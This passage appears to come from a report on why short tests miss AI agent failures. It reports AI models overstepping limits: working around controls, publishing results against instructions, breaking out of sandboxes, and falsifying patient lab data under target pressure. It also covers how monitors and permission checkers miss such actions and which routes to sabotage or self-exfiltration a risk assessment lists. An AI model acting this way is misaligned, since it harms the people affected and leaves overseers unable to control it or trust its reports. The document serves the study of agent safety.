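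The case for relaxing controls is weakest for an agent that can read strangers' messages, access private data and send information out. One successful attack could leak data irreversibly, so the developer should keep human approval for sending data or remove one of those abilities. Removing an ability is safer, because people often approve dangerous actions.

Even when the evidence supports relaxing controls, the safeguard needs a new test when it becomes a default, because more attackers will then have a reason to study it. The developer should let testers adapt their attacks to the version it is about to release.

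## Failures that appear only in long tasks

Given enough time, an agent can get around a control without an attacker's help. On a long-horizon task, an agent works unattended for hours or days through many steps that depend on one another. Some failures in these tasks take time to develop, so short tests can miss them even when the test scenarios are realistic.

### How long runs create failures

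Even a small risk of failure per action adds up over a long run. If every action carried the same risk, a developer could calculate the risk of a long run from short tests, but that estimate will be too low if the risk per action rises during the run.

Suppose an agent never errs in its first 200 actions, then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erring on each later action. Its developer runs 1,000 tests of 100 actions each and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate should be at most 0.003% per action, or about a 3% chance of failure in a run of 1,000 actions. The true chance is 55%, because the tests stopped at 100 actions and errors begin only after 200. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing agents on runs of increasing length and, where possible, recording how many steps they take before their first violation, which in this example would show that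 every failure came after the 200th action.

Agents may also keep trying after a control stops them. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, whereas a model trained for long tasks often kept going. In one case, that model took an hour to get past a restriction. A 30-minute test would have recorded the restriction as effective.

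Persistence does the most damage when a task has no legitimate solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports on the July tests in which agents broke out of an isolated environment. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test. Those 198 tasks (22%) made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other through channels they were not supposed to have. A developer will not see this behaviour if it tests an agent only on tasks the agent can finish. It can add some impossible tasks and count stopping or asking for help as the correct result.

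Some failures come from lost instructions. A long run can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model may summarise the earlier part, and the summary may leave out a restriction. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs.

### A harmless-looking sequence in an office

The hardest failures to spot consist of steps that are each acceptable. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to arrange a two-day trip for 40 employees. On Monday the manager tells it to keep medical information inside the personnel department. The agent then does the following:

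| Day | Action | Why it looks acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Reads the employees' forms on diet and health | It has to order suitable meals and rooms |
| Tuesday | Copies the answers into a spreadsheet beside each name | It needs one list to match people with rooms |
| Wednesday | Moves the spreadsheet to the trip's shared folder | Team leaders want to check the room plan |
| Thursday | Gives the hotel access to the folder | The hotel has asked for the room list |

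By Thursday evening the hotel can read the medical details of 40 people. An approval prompt on Thursday for sharing the trip folder with the hotel would have looked routine to the manager. A short test of folder sharing would probably miss the problem too, because the tester would start with a folder that contained only a room list.

Nobody attacked this agent or gave it a harmful instruction. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of test cases for such failures, describes how an early error can spread through later decisions before it becomes visible. *TRACE* (2026) explains that the evidence in a long run can be hard to find because it may lie in a combination of steps, appear late, or be sparse. All three apply to the trip, where the two facts that matter are an instruction from Monday and the contents of one file.

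Checking the final result would not help much either, since everybody has a room and a meal. Yet *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that developers judge long-running agents almost entirely by whether the final answer passes, and that people cannot read runs of hundreds of steps as fast as agents now produce them.

### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI allowed only limited internal use of the model and monitored it.

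During that period the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. In one incident, it published a result on a public website although it was instructed to report it only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and when a control blocked the attempt, the model worked around it.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new evaluations and retrained the model, partly so that it would remember instructions for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that reads the whole run as it happens and can pause the session and alert the user, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done. After testing the new safeguards, OpenAI restored limited internal access, and on 20 July it reported that the model had been back in use for several weeks.

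Forgetfulness does not explain the second incident well, because the model told its user that it was working around the control. The blogger thezvi accepts that better memory for instructions probably helped, but argues that the central problem was a model putting its goal ahead of its instructions. If so, reminding the model of its instructions would not be enough to stop it.

### The evidence for restoring access

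OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity. The test benefits from using real failures, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI also notes that the model might not attempt the same action each time.

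The number of replays matters, and OpenAI did not publish it. If the safeguards missed nothing serious in 20 independent replays, their true rate of serious misses in such situations could still be as high as 14%. With 200 replays, the upper bound would be 1.5%.

OpenAI's severity ratings are hard for outsiders to check. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that could have stopped every program it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out. Such actions may be minor in a research environment, but the same command could be serious on a hospital's live system, so the ratings don't carry over to a wider release.

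The weeks without an observed serious circumvention are more realistic evidence, because the model was doing real work. Their value depends on how many independent runs employees completed, which is again missing. If they completed 400, the upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention is about 0.75% per run, but if they completed 40, it is about 7%. Long tasks also make this evidence slow to collect. If each run lasts a week, 20 copies of an agent need 15 weeks to complete the 300 runs without an observed serious circumvention that support a bound of 1%, and by then the developer may want to release a newer model.

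These bounds assume that OpenAI would have noticed a serious circumvention. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during evaluations that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. OpenAI has not said that the model mainly responsible was the one it had paused, but the incident shows that an organisation can observe no problem in one place while a serious one develops elsewhere. Thezvi also points out that the word "serious" implies that OpenAI had probably observed lesser circumventions.

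OpenAI did not publish the number of incidents, the failure rates before and after the changes, or how often the new monitor stopped acceptable work. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of any improvement came from the retrained model attempting fewer violations and how much came from the monitor catching more of them. OpenAI also reported no outside review before it restored access. The METR review that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring began only on 21 July, according to Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

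In September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help other developers write tests, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them without also knowing how many runs had no incident.

The published evidence reasonably supports OpenAI's decision to restore limited access inside the company with a monitor that could pause the model. It would be poor support for giving the model to customers or removing the monitor.

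### Two readings of the case

For sceptics, the case confirms that a developer cannot rely on its tests when a model becomes able to work in a new way. OpenAI has extensive experience of testing models, and its evaluations still missed the behaviour. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result that the model had published, but other people had already used it in their own work. The harm was small only because the result was a better way to train a small language model rather than private data.

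Advocates of staged release can cite the same events as a success. The first users were inside the company, OpenAI noticed the problem while access was still limited, and it was willing to take a useful model away from its own researchers. It also gained tests it could not have written beforehand. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is some evidence that the tests measured the right thing.

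Both readings fit the facts. The original tests were too weak to justify unrestricted use, and the limits on access kept that weakness from doing much damage. The disagreement is about the next model. Thezvi praises the pause but argues that releasing in steps works only if the developer uses each failure to fix the underlying problem. A developer that only blocks each new trick will depend more on its monitor as its models become more capable.

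OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how often the model attempts a violation, including blocked attempts. A falling rate would suggest that the retraining, and not only the monitor, had worked.

### Monitoring whole runs

A monitor that checks only the agent's current action would probably let the hotel open the trip folder. To flag the problem, it would need a record that the folder contains medical details and that the manager restricted them on Monday. A whole-run monitor therefore has to track earlier instructions and where information has gone.

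Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a monitor to forecast what might follow from an agent's steps so far, then judge the run using that forecast. Such a monitor might warn on Wednesday that outsiders could later gain access to the folder. Across four sets of safety tests, JANUS improved protection by an average of 15.9 percentage points over other monitors, and agents completed 5.1 percentage points more of their harmless tasks. These results also come from bounded evaluations, so a developer would still have to check them on its own agents' runs.

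False alarms become a bigger problem as runs get longer. If a monitor had the 0.4% false-block rate from auto mode's March test and checked each of 1,000 actions, it would wrongly interrupt a run four times on average. If its errors were independent, 98% of runs would have at least one false alarm. An agent working overnight might wait until morning for an answer. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) warns that an overly cautious monitor could disrupt legitimate expert work or lead people to rely too much on its alarms.

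OpenAI says it made its first whole-run monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. That tuning relaxes a control. Fewer needless blocks can mean more misses, as they did for auto mode, so OpenAI would need to repeat the replay after each adjustment.

Somebody must also decide what happens after an alarm. In the system OpenAI described in July, the user examines the paused run and can let it continue. The user wants the task finished and may get used to dismissing alarms, just as people get used to approving prompts. In August, OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for the most severe alarms in its research systems. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

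By October, OpenAI's internal monitoring had several layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, asks people to try to defeat it, and audits current internal traffic. The audits are a useful addition to the July replay because they can reveal previously unrecorded failures.

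### Why test length has to keep moving

Even a test that covers today's long tasks will become too short as models improve. METR tracks this improvement with the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which an agent should succeed with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

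If the length of the tasks that models can complete grows tenfold in a year, a test set with tasks of up to 27 hours would cover only half of that range by March 2027. By November 2027, the range would extend to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks for one person.

METR's 27-hour time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs. An agent may finish such a task in far less time, or spend days on a task that a person could do in an hour. So a developer cannot conclude from this figure that an agent is safe to leave alone for 27 hours. At a 50% time horizon, the agent also fails half of the tasks of that length, and the figure does not measure whether it fails safely.

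ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend matters more for planning tests, because at the current pace a 2.3-fold error shifts the date when models reach a given task length by only about four months.

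A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Difficulty rises much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer lengthens its tests from 3 to 30 minutes and sees no new failures, the reason may be that the longer tests are barely harder.

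METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. An agent may therefore be unready to run an office for a day even if it can write software for the equivalent of three working days.

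Developers should therefore test their agents on runs as long as those in actual use, measured in actions and in hours of unattended work. OpenAI likewise concluded from its paused model that evaluations should match the length of real runs. Until those tests exist, a developer can make the agent stop and report to a person when its run reaches the longest length tested so far. The clean-up agent in the earlier example took about 30 actions per run. If its users start giving it whole company archives that take 3,000 actions, the developer needs new tests at that length, even though the model, tools and instructions are the same.

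## Unclear instructions and pressure from the people using agents

An agent can fail more often in real use than in a test even if its model, tools and run length are the same, because people instruct it differently. Users and operators (the businesses that deploy an agent) leave out limits that a tester would have spelled out. They also push for results with deadlines and targets that the test did not include.

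### Limits that nobody stated

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on 69 kinds of operations work, the job of keeping a company's software and servers running. Within each task, only the clarity of the instruction varied, while the environment and the correct action stayed the same. The agents crossed at least one boundary in between 56% and 68% of runs. When a request was vague, they usually guessed what it covered and carried on rather than giving up.

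A tester can hide this problem by writing careful instructions. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, took scenarios that told the agent what it was authorised to do and removed only that statement. Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 0% to 17.1%. With the statement, the agent only has to compare its action with the text, whereas in ordinary work it has to infer the limits. If the clean-up agent's developer tests it with "delete only my own files that no program uses", a perfect score is weak evidence of what it will do when told to "clean up the old files".

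### Two tests of automatic permission checkers

Unstated limits also affect the software that approves an agent's actions. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 operations tasks, which involved deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services or removing stored files. Some requests named the exact item, and others gave only a ticket number or a range of tickets.

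A fixed rule determined the right answer to each task. The agent could change only items with the right ticket number, owner and environment, and had to leave similar items alone. Claude Opus labeled each action by comparing it with the right answer, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were out of scope. Auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of the out-of-scope changes and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. The classifier itself allowed 70% of the out-of-scope changes it judged. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

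Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on actions from its employees' ordinary sessions. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, so they warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's figure. Readers can't use the 81% to predict how often auto mode fails in routine work, or the 17% to predict how it handles vague requests.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, published in November 2026. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected any item outside the permitted set, whatever the permission checker had decided. The checkers missed 13 of 24 such actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%).

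Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions but also 37% of acceptable ones. The checkers in the other two products blocked acceptable actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. None of the three differences was large enough to rule out chance. On these tasks, a block was therefore almost no help in telling whether an action was within scope.

Stronger models did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues gave the same decisions to a stronger model from each company, and misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. Misses fell for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to complete its review, which the product treats as a block.

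Both studies used the same tasks, so the second one confirms the problem in more products but not in other kinds of work.

### Stating the scope

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request with the missing limits. In a file clean-up, for example, it might allow the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to one particular project. The checkers judged the recorded actions again, with and without this sentence:

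| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Missed with the original request | Missed with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

Claude Code's checker missed 67% of its 24 actions this time and 54% during the original runs, although the actions and requests were the same. A miss rate based on one decision for each of 24 actions is therefore a rough estimate.

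The added sentence also cut the share of acceptable actions that the checker blocked, from between 10% and 42% to 2% or 3%. Both errors fell because the checker had information it previously lacked.

The agents themselves improved even more. Yang and colleagues had each agent redo all 128 tasks with the scope stated, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

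These results show what clear limits can achieve at best. Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the answer key, so every sentence was complete and correct. The study did not test partial statements, though a user in a hurry may mention the environment and forget the owner. The runs also covered only four kinds of work, so they provide less evidence about unfamiliar tasks than 384 unrelated runs would.

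### Whether a checker fails when it allows what nobody forbade

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

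One view is that the checker made no mistake, because nobody told it about the rule. Ji and colleagues call their labels objective, since the labels follow mechanically from a fixed policy. But the checker never saw the full policy, so a miss may be due to what the user left out rather than an error of judgement.

The opposite view is that a careful assistant should ask when it doesn't know whose files it may delete. Anthropic already instructs its classifier to interpret requests narrowly. By that standard, approving the deletion of a colleague's files is an error, and the colleague loses the files whichever view is right.

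The right standard for a test depends on the decision it will inform. A developer choosing between two checkers wants to know which one applies rules better, so its test can state every limit. To decide whether a checker should replace human approval, a developer needs the checker's miss rate on requests as people actually write them. It also needs to know how well the users who wrote those requests judge the same actions, which Anthropic's August study of plainly dangerous commands did not test.

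Even after the scope was stated, Codex's checker often identified an action as having little authorisation but still approved it because it assessed the possible damage as limited. The operator can correct this by making stated limits binding even when the expected damage is small.

### Deadlines, targets and threats

An agent that has been told its limits may still break them when somebody demands results. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested this with 979 simulated scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the spread of AI systems without human control. Each agent had a safe tool that always returned an error and a harmful tool that its instructions forbade. In the tests with pressure, the agent received up to 12 increasingly intense messages about, for example, an approaching deadline, lost revenue or its own replacement.

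| Model | Used the harmful tool without pressure | Used it under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

When asked, the models almost always replied that the harmful tool was forbidden. Knowing the rule did not stop them from breaking it.

However, the agents under pressure also had more opportunities to use the harmful tool. An agent without pressure had one round of up to 12 turns, whereas an agent under pressure could have 13 such rounds. If o3 had an independent 2.2% chance of using the harmful tool in each round, it would do so in 25% of scenarios after 13 rounds, even without pressure. Its actual rate of 10.5% therefore does not show that pressure mattered. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half its actual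 rate, so extra rounds are less likely to explain that model's result. A fairer comparison would have sent the unpressured agents the same number of neutral messages.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on targets that conflict with rules. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify. In the May 2026 version of the study, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

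Each scenario had one version that demanded the result ("we must ensure") and another that only mentioned that a good result was desirable. Across all 12 models, agents broke the rules in about 34% of the completed pairs when the prompt demanded the result and 29% when it did not. The small gap suggests that gentle wording offers little protection. Both versions set a target, so the study cannot show how much the target itself contributed. Li and colleagues caution that their scenarios are a stress test and do not estimate how often deployed agents misbehave.

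### Targets that no permitted action can reach

The best-controlled experiment changed only the target. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, ran eight models, including GPT-5.4, in two simulated jobs for 30 rounds each. One job was to manage investments within a limit on risky holdings, and the other was to set wages at or above a legal minimum. In one version the target stayed the same throughout. In the other it became harder every ten rounds. The table gives the average share of decisions that broke the rule:

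| Rounds | Both jobs, fixed target | Investments, rising target | Wages, rising target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–20 | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| 21–30 | 0% | 84.0% | 43.8% |

The models began to break the rules when the target became impossible to meet legally, rather than getting steadily worse as the targets rose. In the wage job, this happened in the last ten rounds, when the target wage was 2,200 yuan and the legal minimum was 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid illegal wages at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 never did, but it broke the investment limit in every decision of the last 20 rounds. A model's good record under pressure in one job is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

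Ling and colleagues also tested single decisions. All eight models refused when a user explicitly asked for a trade above the investment limit, but two of them broke the limit more than 90% of the time when given only a target for returns. A developer that tested only explicit requests would have recorded no failures.

Threats may matter more than ambitious targets. *MemeEconomy* (2026) simulated agents competing for approval points and tested the parts of a desperate situation separately. Raising the target had a modest effect on three models. Most of the situation's effect came from the warning that an agent that missed the target would be removed from the simulation.

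None of these experiments included the newest models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and newer models are not always more resistant. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, the violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, while the leading Claude model's rate stayed close to zero.

### Pressure together with missing limits

Pressure and missing limits can reinforce each other. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied both in 1,200 simulated runs of ordinary work, such as sorting a mailbox or releasing software, using five models. In some runs, the software's summary of the agent's earlier work left out the limits, as can happen in long tasks.

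When the instructions left out the limits and a forbidden action was possible, agents broke the limits in 49.3% of runs without pressure and 60.7% with it. The rise was larger for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 36.7% to 63.3%, but one of the five models broke them slightly less often under pressure. There were only 150 runs with pressure and 150 without, so an overall gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 20 if pressure had no effect.

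Missing limits had a much larger effect. In ten further kinds of work, all under pressure, agents broke the limits in 62% of 250 runs when the summary left out the limits, and in none of 250 runs when they could still read the original limits. In the first set of runs, however, agents that could see the limits and had an opportunity to break them did so 9% of the time.

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, found a similar pattern in a simulated investment firm with 38 employees. The agent had to email quarterly reports to clients who met three conditions, including consent to marketing. A manager then sent six messages pressing for more recipients, though none gave permission to ignore the conditions. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions included the conditions and in 13 of 15 when they didn't. In the worst of those 13 runs, it emailed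 220 people when only 14 were eligible.

In ten runs with written conditions and no pressure, the agent never widened its audience. Voroshilov did not run the agent with unwritten conditions and no pressure, so the study cannot show how much harm the vague instructions alone would have caused. It also relied mainly on one model.

In all 15 pressured runs with written conditions, the agent searched for people outside the permitted group, but it emailed such people in only four. An operator that monitors searches as well as emails could therefore notice the effect of a manager's demands before anyone receives an unlawful email.

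### Twenty researchers and live agents

Unlike simulated managers, who follow a script, real people improvise. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and a chat server. The researchers were free to try to break the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and identified at least ten significant security breaches.

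One researcher, who did not own the agent, asked it to keep a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After she asked repeatedly and gave her approval, it wiped its own email setup and reported success. The email remained on the provider's server, but the agent's owner could no longer access email through the agent. In another case, a researcher told an agent that time was running out and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

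Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. They did not count attempts, so the results don't give a failure rate. The agents were also early prototypes with unusually broad permissions, and they resisted some attempts, such as a request to help forge emails.

The study can still refute a claim that such agents never reveal private messages to strangers. In the study, several people could give an agent orders and return after a refusal, and the agent had to work out whose wishes counted. A scripted test may omit these conditions. An operator that has tested an agent only with its owner's requests should not assume that the result holds once outsiders can write to the agent.

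### What an operator has to hold constant

A test result applies only while people use the agent much as they did in the test. The operator controls some of these conditions directly, including its standing instructions to the agent. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models plainly harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. Models took harmful actions in 2.76% of trials when the operator's instructions told them to consider ethics and refuse harmful requests, and in 13.64% when the instructions were neutral. An operator that shortens its instructions after a test should therefore repeat the test, even if the deleted lines seem obvious.

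An agent's failures also depend on its role and the data it works with. In Li and colleagues' study, models often manipulated results when preparing a paper for a journal (66.7% of runs) but rarely when preparing a very similar grant renewal application (4.5%). When Voroshilov changed only the investment firm's customer records, the agent's searches dropped a different condition. Two firms could therefore buy the same agent, give it the same instructions and see different failures.

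Operators have less control over how clearly users write. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, about 10% of Claude Code's tasks ended with out-of-scope changes, compared with none when the request stated the scope. At those rates, if users send 1,000 such requests a month and 900 state the scope, about 10 tasks would end with out-of-scope changes. If only 500 state it, about 50 would, even with the same agent and checker.

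The operator can measure this share in real requests and match it in the test. It can also make the limits less dependent on users. Before it starts, the clean-up agent could ask whose files it may delete, or the operator could give it access only to the user's own files. Voroshilov found that restricting the agent's tools to permitted data was enough to prevent unlawful messages. Asking more questions has a downside, which Yang and colleagues did not measure, and users may answer them as carelessly as they answer approval prompts.

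Changes to an agent's targets need the same attention as changes to its tools. Suppose the head of payments at the online shop tells its refund agent to cut refunds by a third. The agent can do this honestly if a third of current refunds are unjustified, but if nearly all are justified, it can meet the target only by refusing customers who are owed money. The shop's rule already restores staff approval when anybody changes the model, tools or instructions, and a new target should count as a change of instructions. Before relaxing approval again, the shop should test the agent on the new target, including cases where it should report that the target cannot be met.

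## Whether developers and regulators hold to safety thresholds

The shop writes the rule for its own refund agent and saves staff time whenever the agent passes. AI developers are in a similar position. Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests it cited when it made auto mode the default, and OpenAI itself decided when its paused model could be used again.

A developer can favour release without falsifying anything. If the pass mark is a 0.5% failure rate, the clean-up agent passes on its observed rate of 0.2% but fails on the upper confidence bound of 0.63%, so the developer can pick the figure that permits release. The developer can also decide after a failed test that the pass mark was too strict.

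A great deal of money depends on such choices. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did so on 19 November, in an offering of about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of criticisms by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that such deals are ordinary business. Even so, a company with those bills needs income from new models, so delaying their release is expensive. A serious accident would also cost the company money, but much of the harm would fall on other people.

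### The claims behind Anthropic's rating

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of catastrophic risk. The one released on 14 August 2026 covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic considers how a model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models or copy itself to outside computers.

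The assessment covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. Anthropic separates three kinds of misalignment and makes claims about each:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already observed | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
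| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

For each kind, the risk is roughly:

chance that the misalignment exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that safeguards fail

Anthropic also claims that its eight routes cover the threat well enough and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Most of these claims depend on the models being unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", Anthropic's term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to evaluate and control it. If the models lack this ability, people would probably have noticed any severe misalignment, so the fact that nobody has is evidence that there is none.

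Alignment tests are one of four grounds Anthropic gives for the claim that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely. The others are its experience with earlier models, its review of how it trained these ones, and experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave. Those models misbehaved conspicuously, which suggests that testers would notice similar misbehaviour in a real model. Anthropic became less confident in this last argument after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

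The value of a clean test result depends heavily on the claim about covert capabilities. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic puts the chance of severe misalignment at 10% before testing. If the tests would expose it nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.1%. If a model could hide its misalignment well enough that the tests would expose it only three times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to 7.2%.

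Anthropic's case for its safeguards has a similar structure. The company expects that a misaligned model would need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would be monitored, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then intervene. If monitors had an independent 40% chance of catching each attempt, they would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of five. The chance would fall to 40% if the model needed only one attempt, and lower still if it chose an unmonitored place. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the company disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

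Anthropic states four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Evaluation awareness may be more common than it appears. Models may also have misalignment that appears only in particular situations and is harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Each of these would weaken both the tests and the monitoring, so the two are not independent safeguards.

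### From "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic rated this risk "very low". When it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

The change counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company about to sell shares had reason to leave the rating alone. But it is hard to interpret, partly because neither rating corresponds to a published probability. The February report also called the threat "sabotage" and organised its supporting claims differently, so readers cannot easily tell how much of the change came from riskier models and how much from a different assessment method. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the records of the British cybersecurity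 test in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets when it published the August report.

In the same document, Anthropic announced updated thresholds for two other dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. The updates did not necessarily loosen the thresholds, but anyone checking whether a model has crossed one now has to establish which version applied at the time.

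### METR's review

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed in March that the risk was very low but not negligible. It doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer does not have this evidence when deciding whether to release a new model.

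METR published its review of the August rating on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the "low" rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

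The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. But if Anthropic had vetoed a harsher review, readers might never have heard of it.

Anthropic has since agreed to wider access. In September Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. METR's next review used extensive private data under better terms. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

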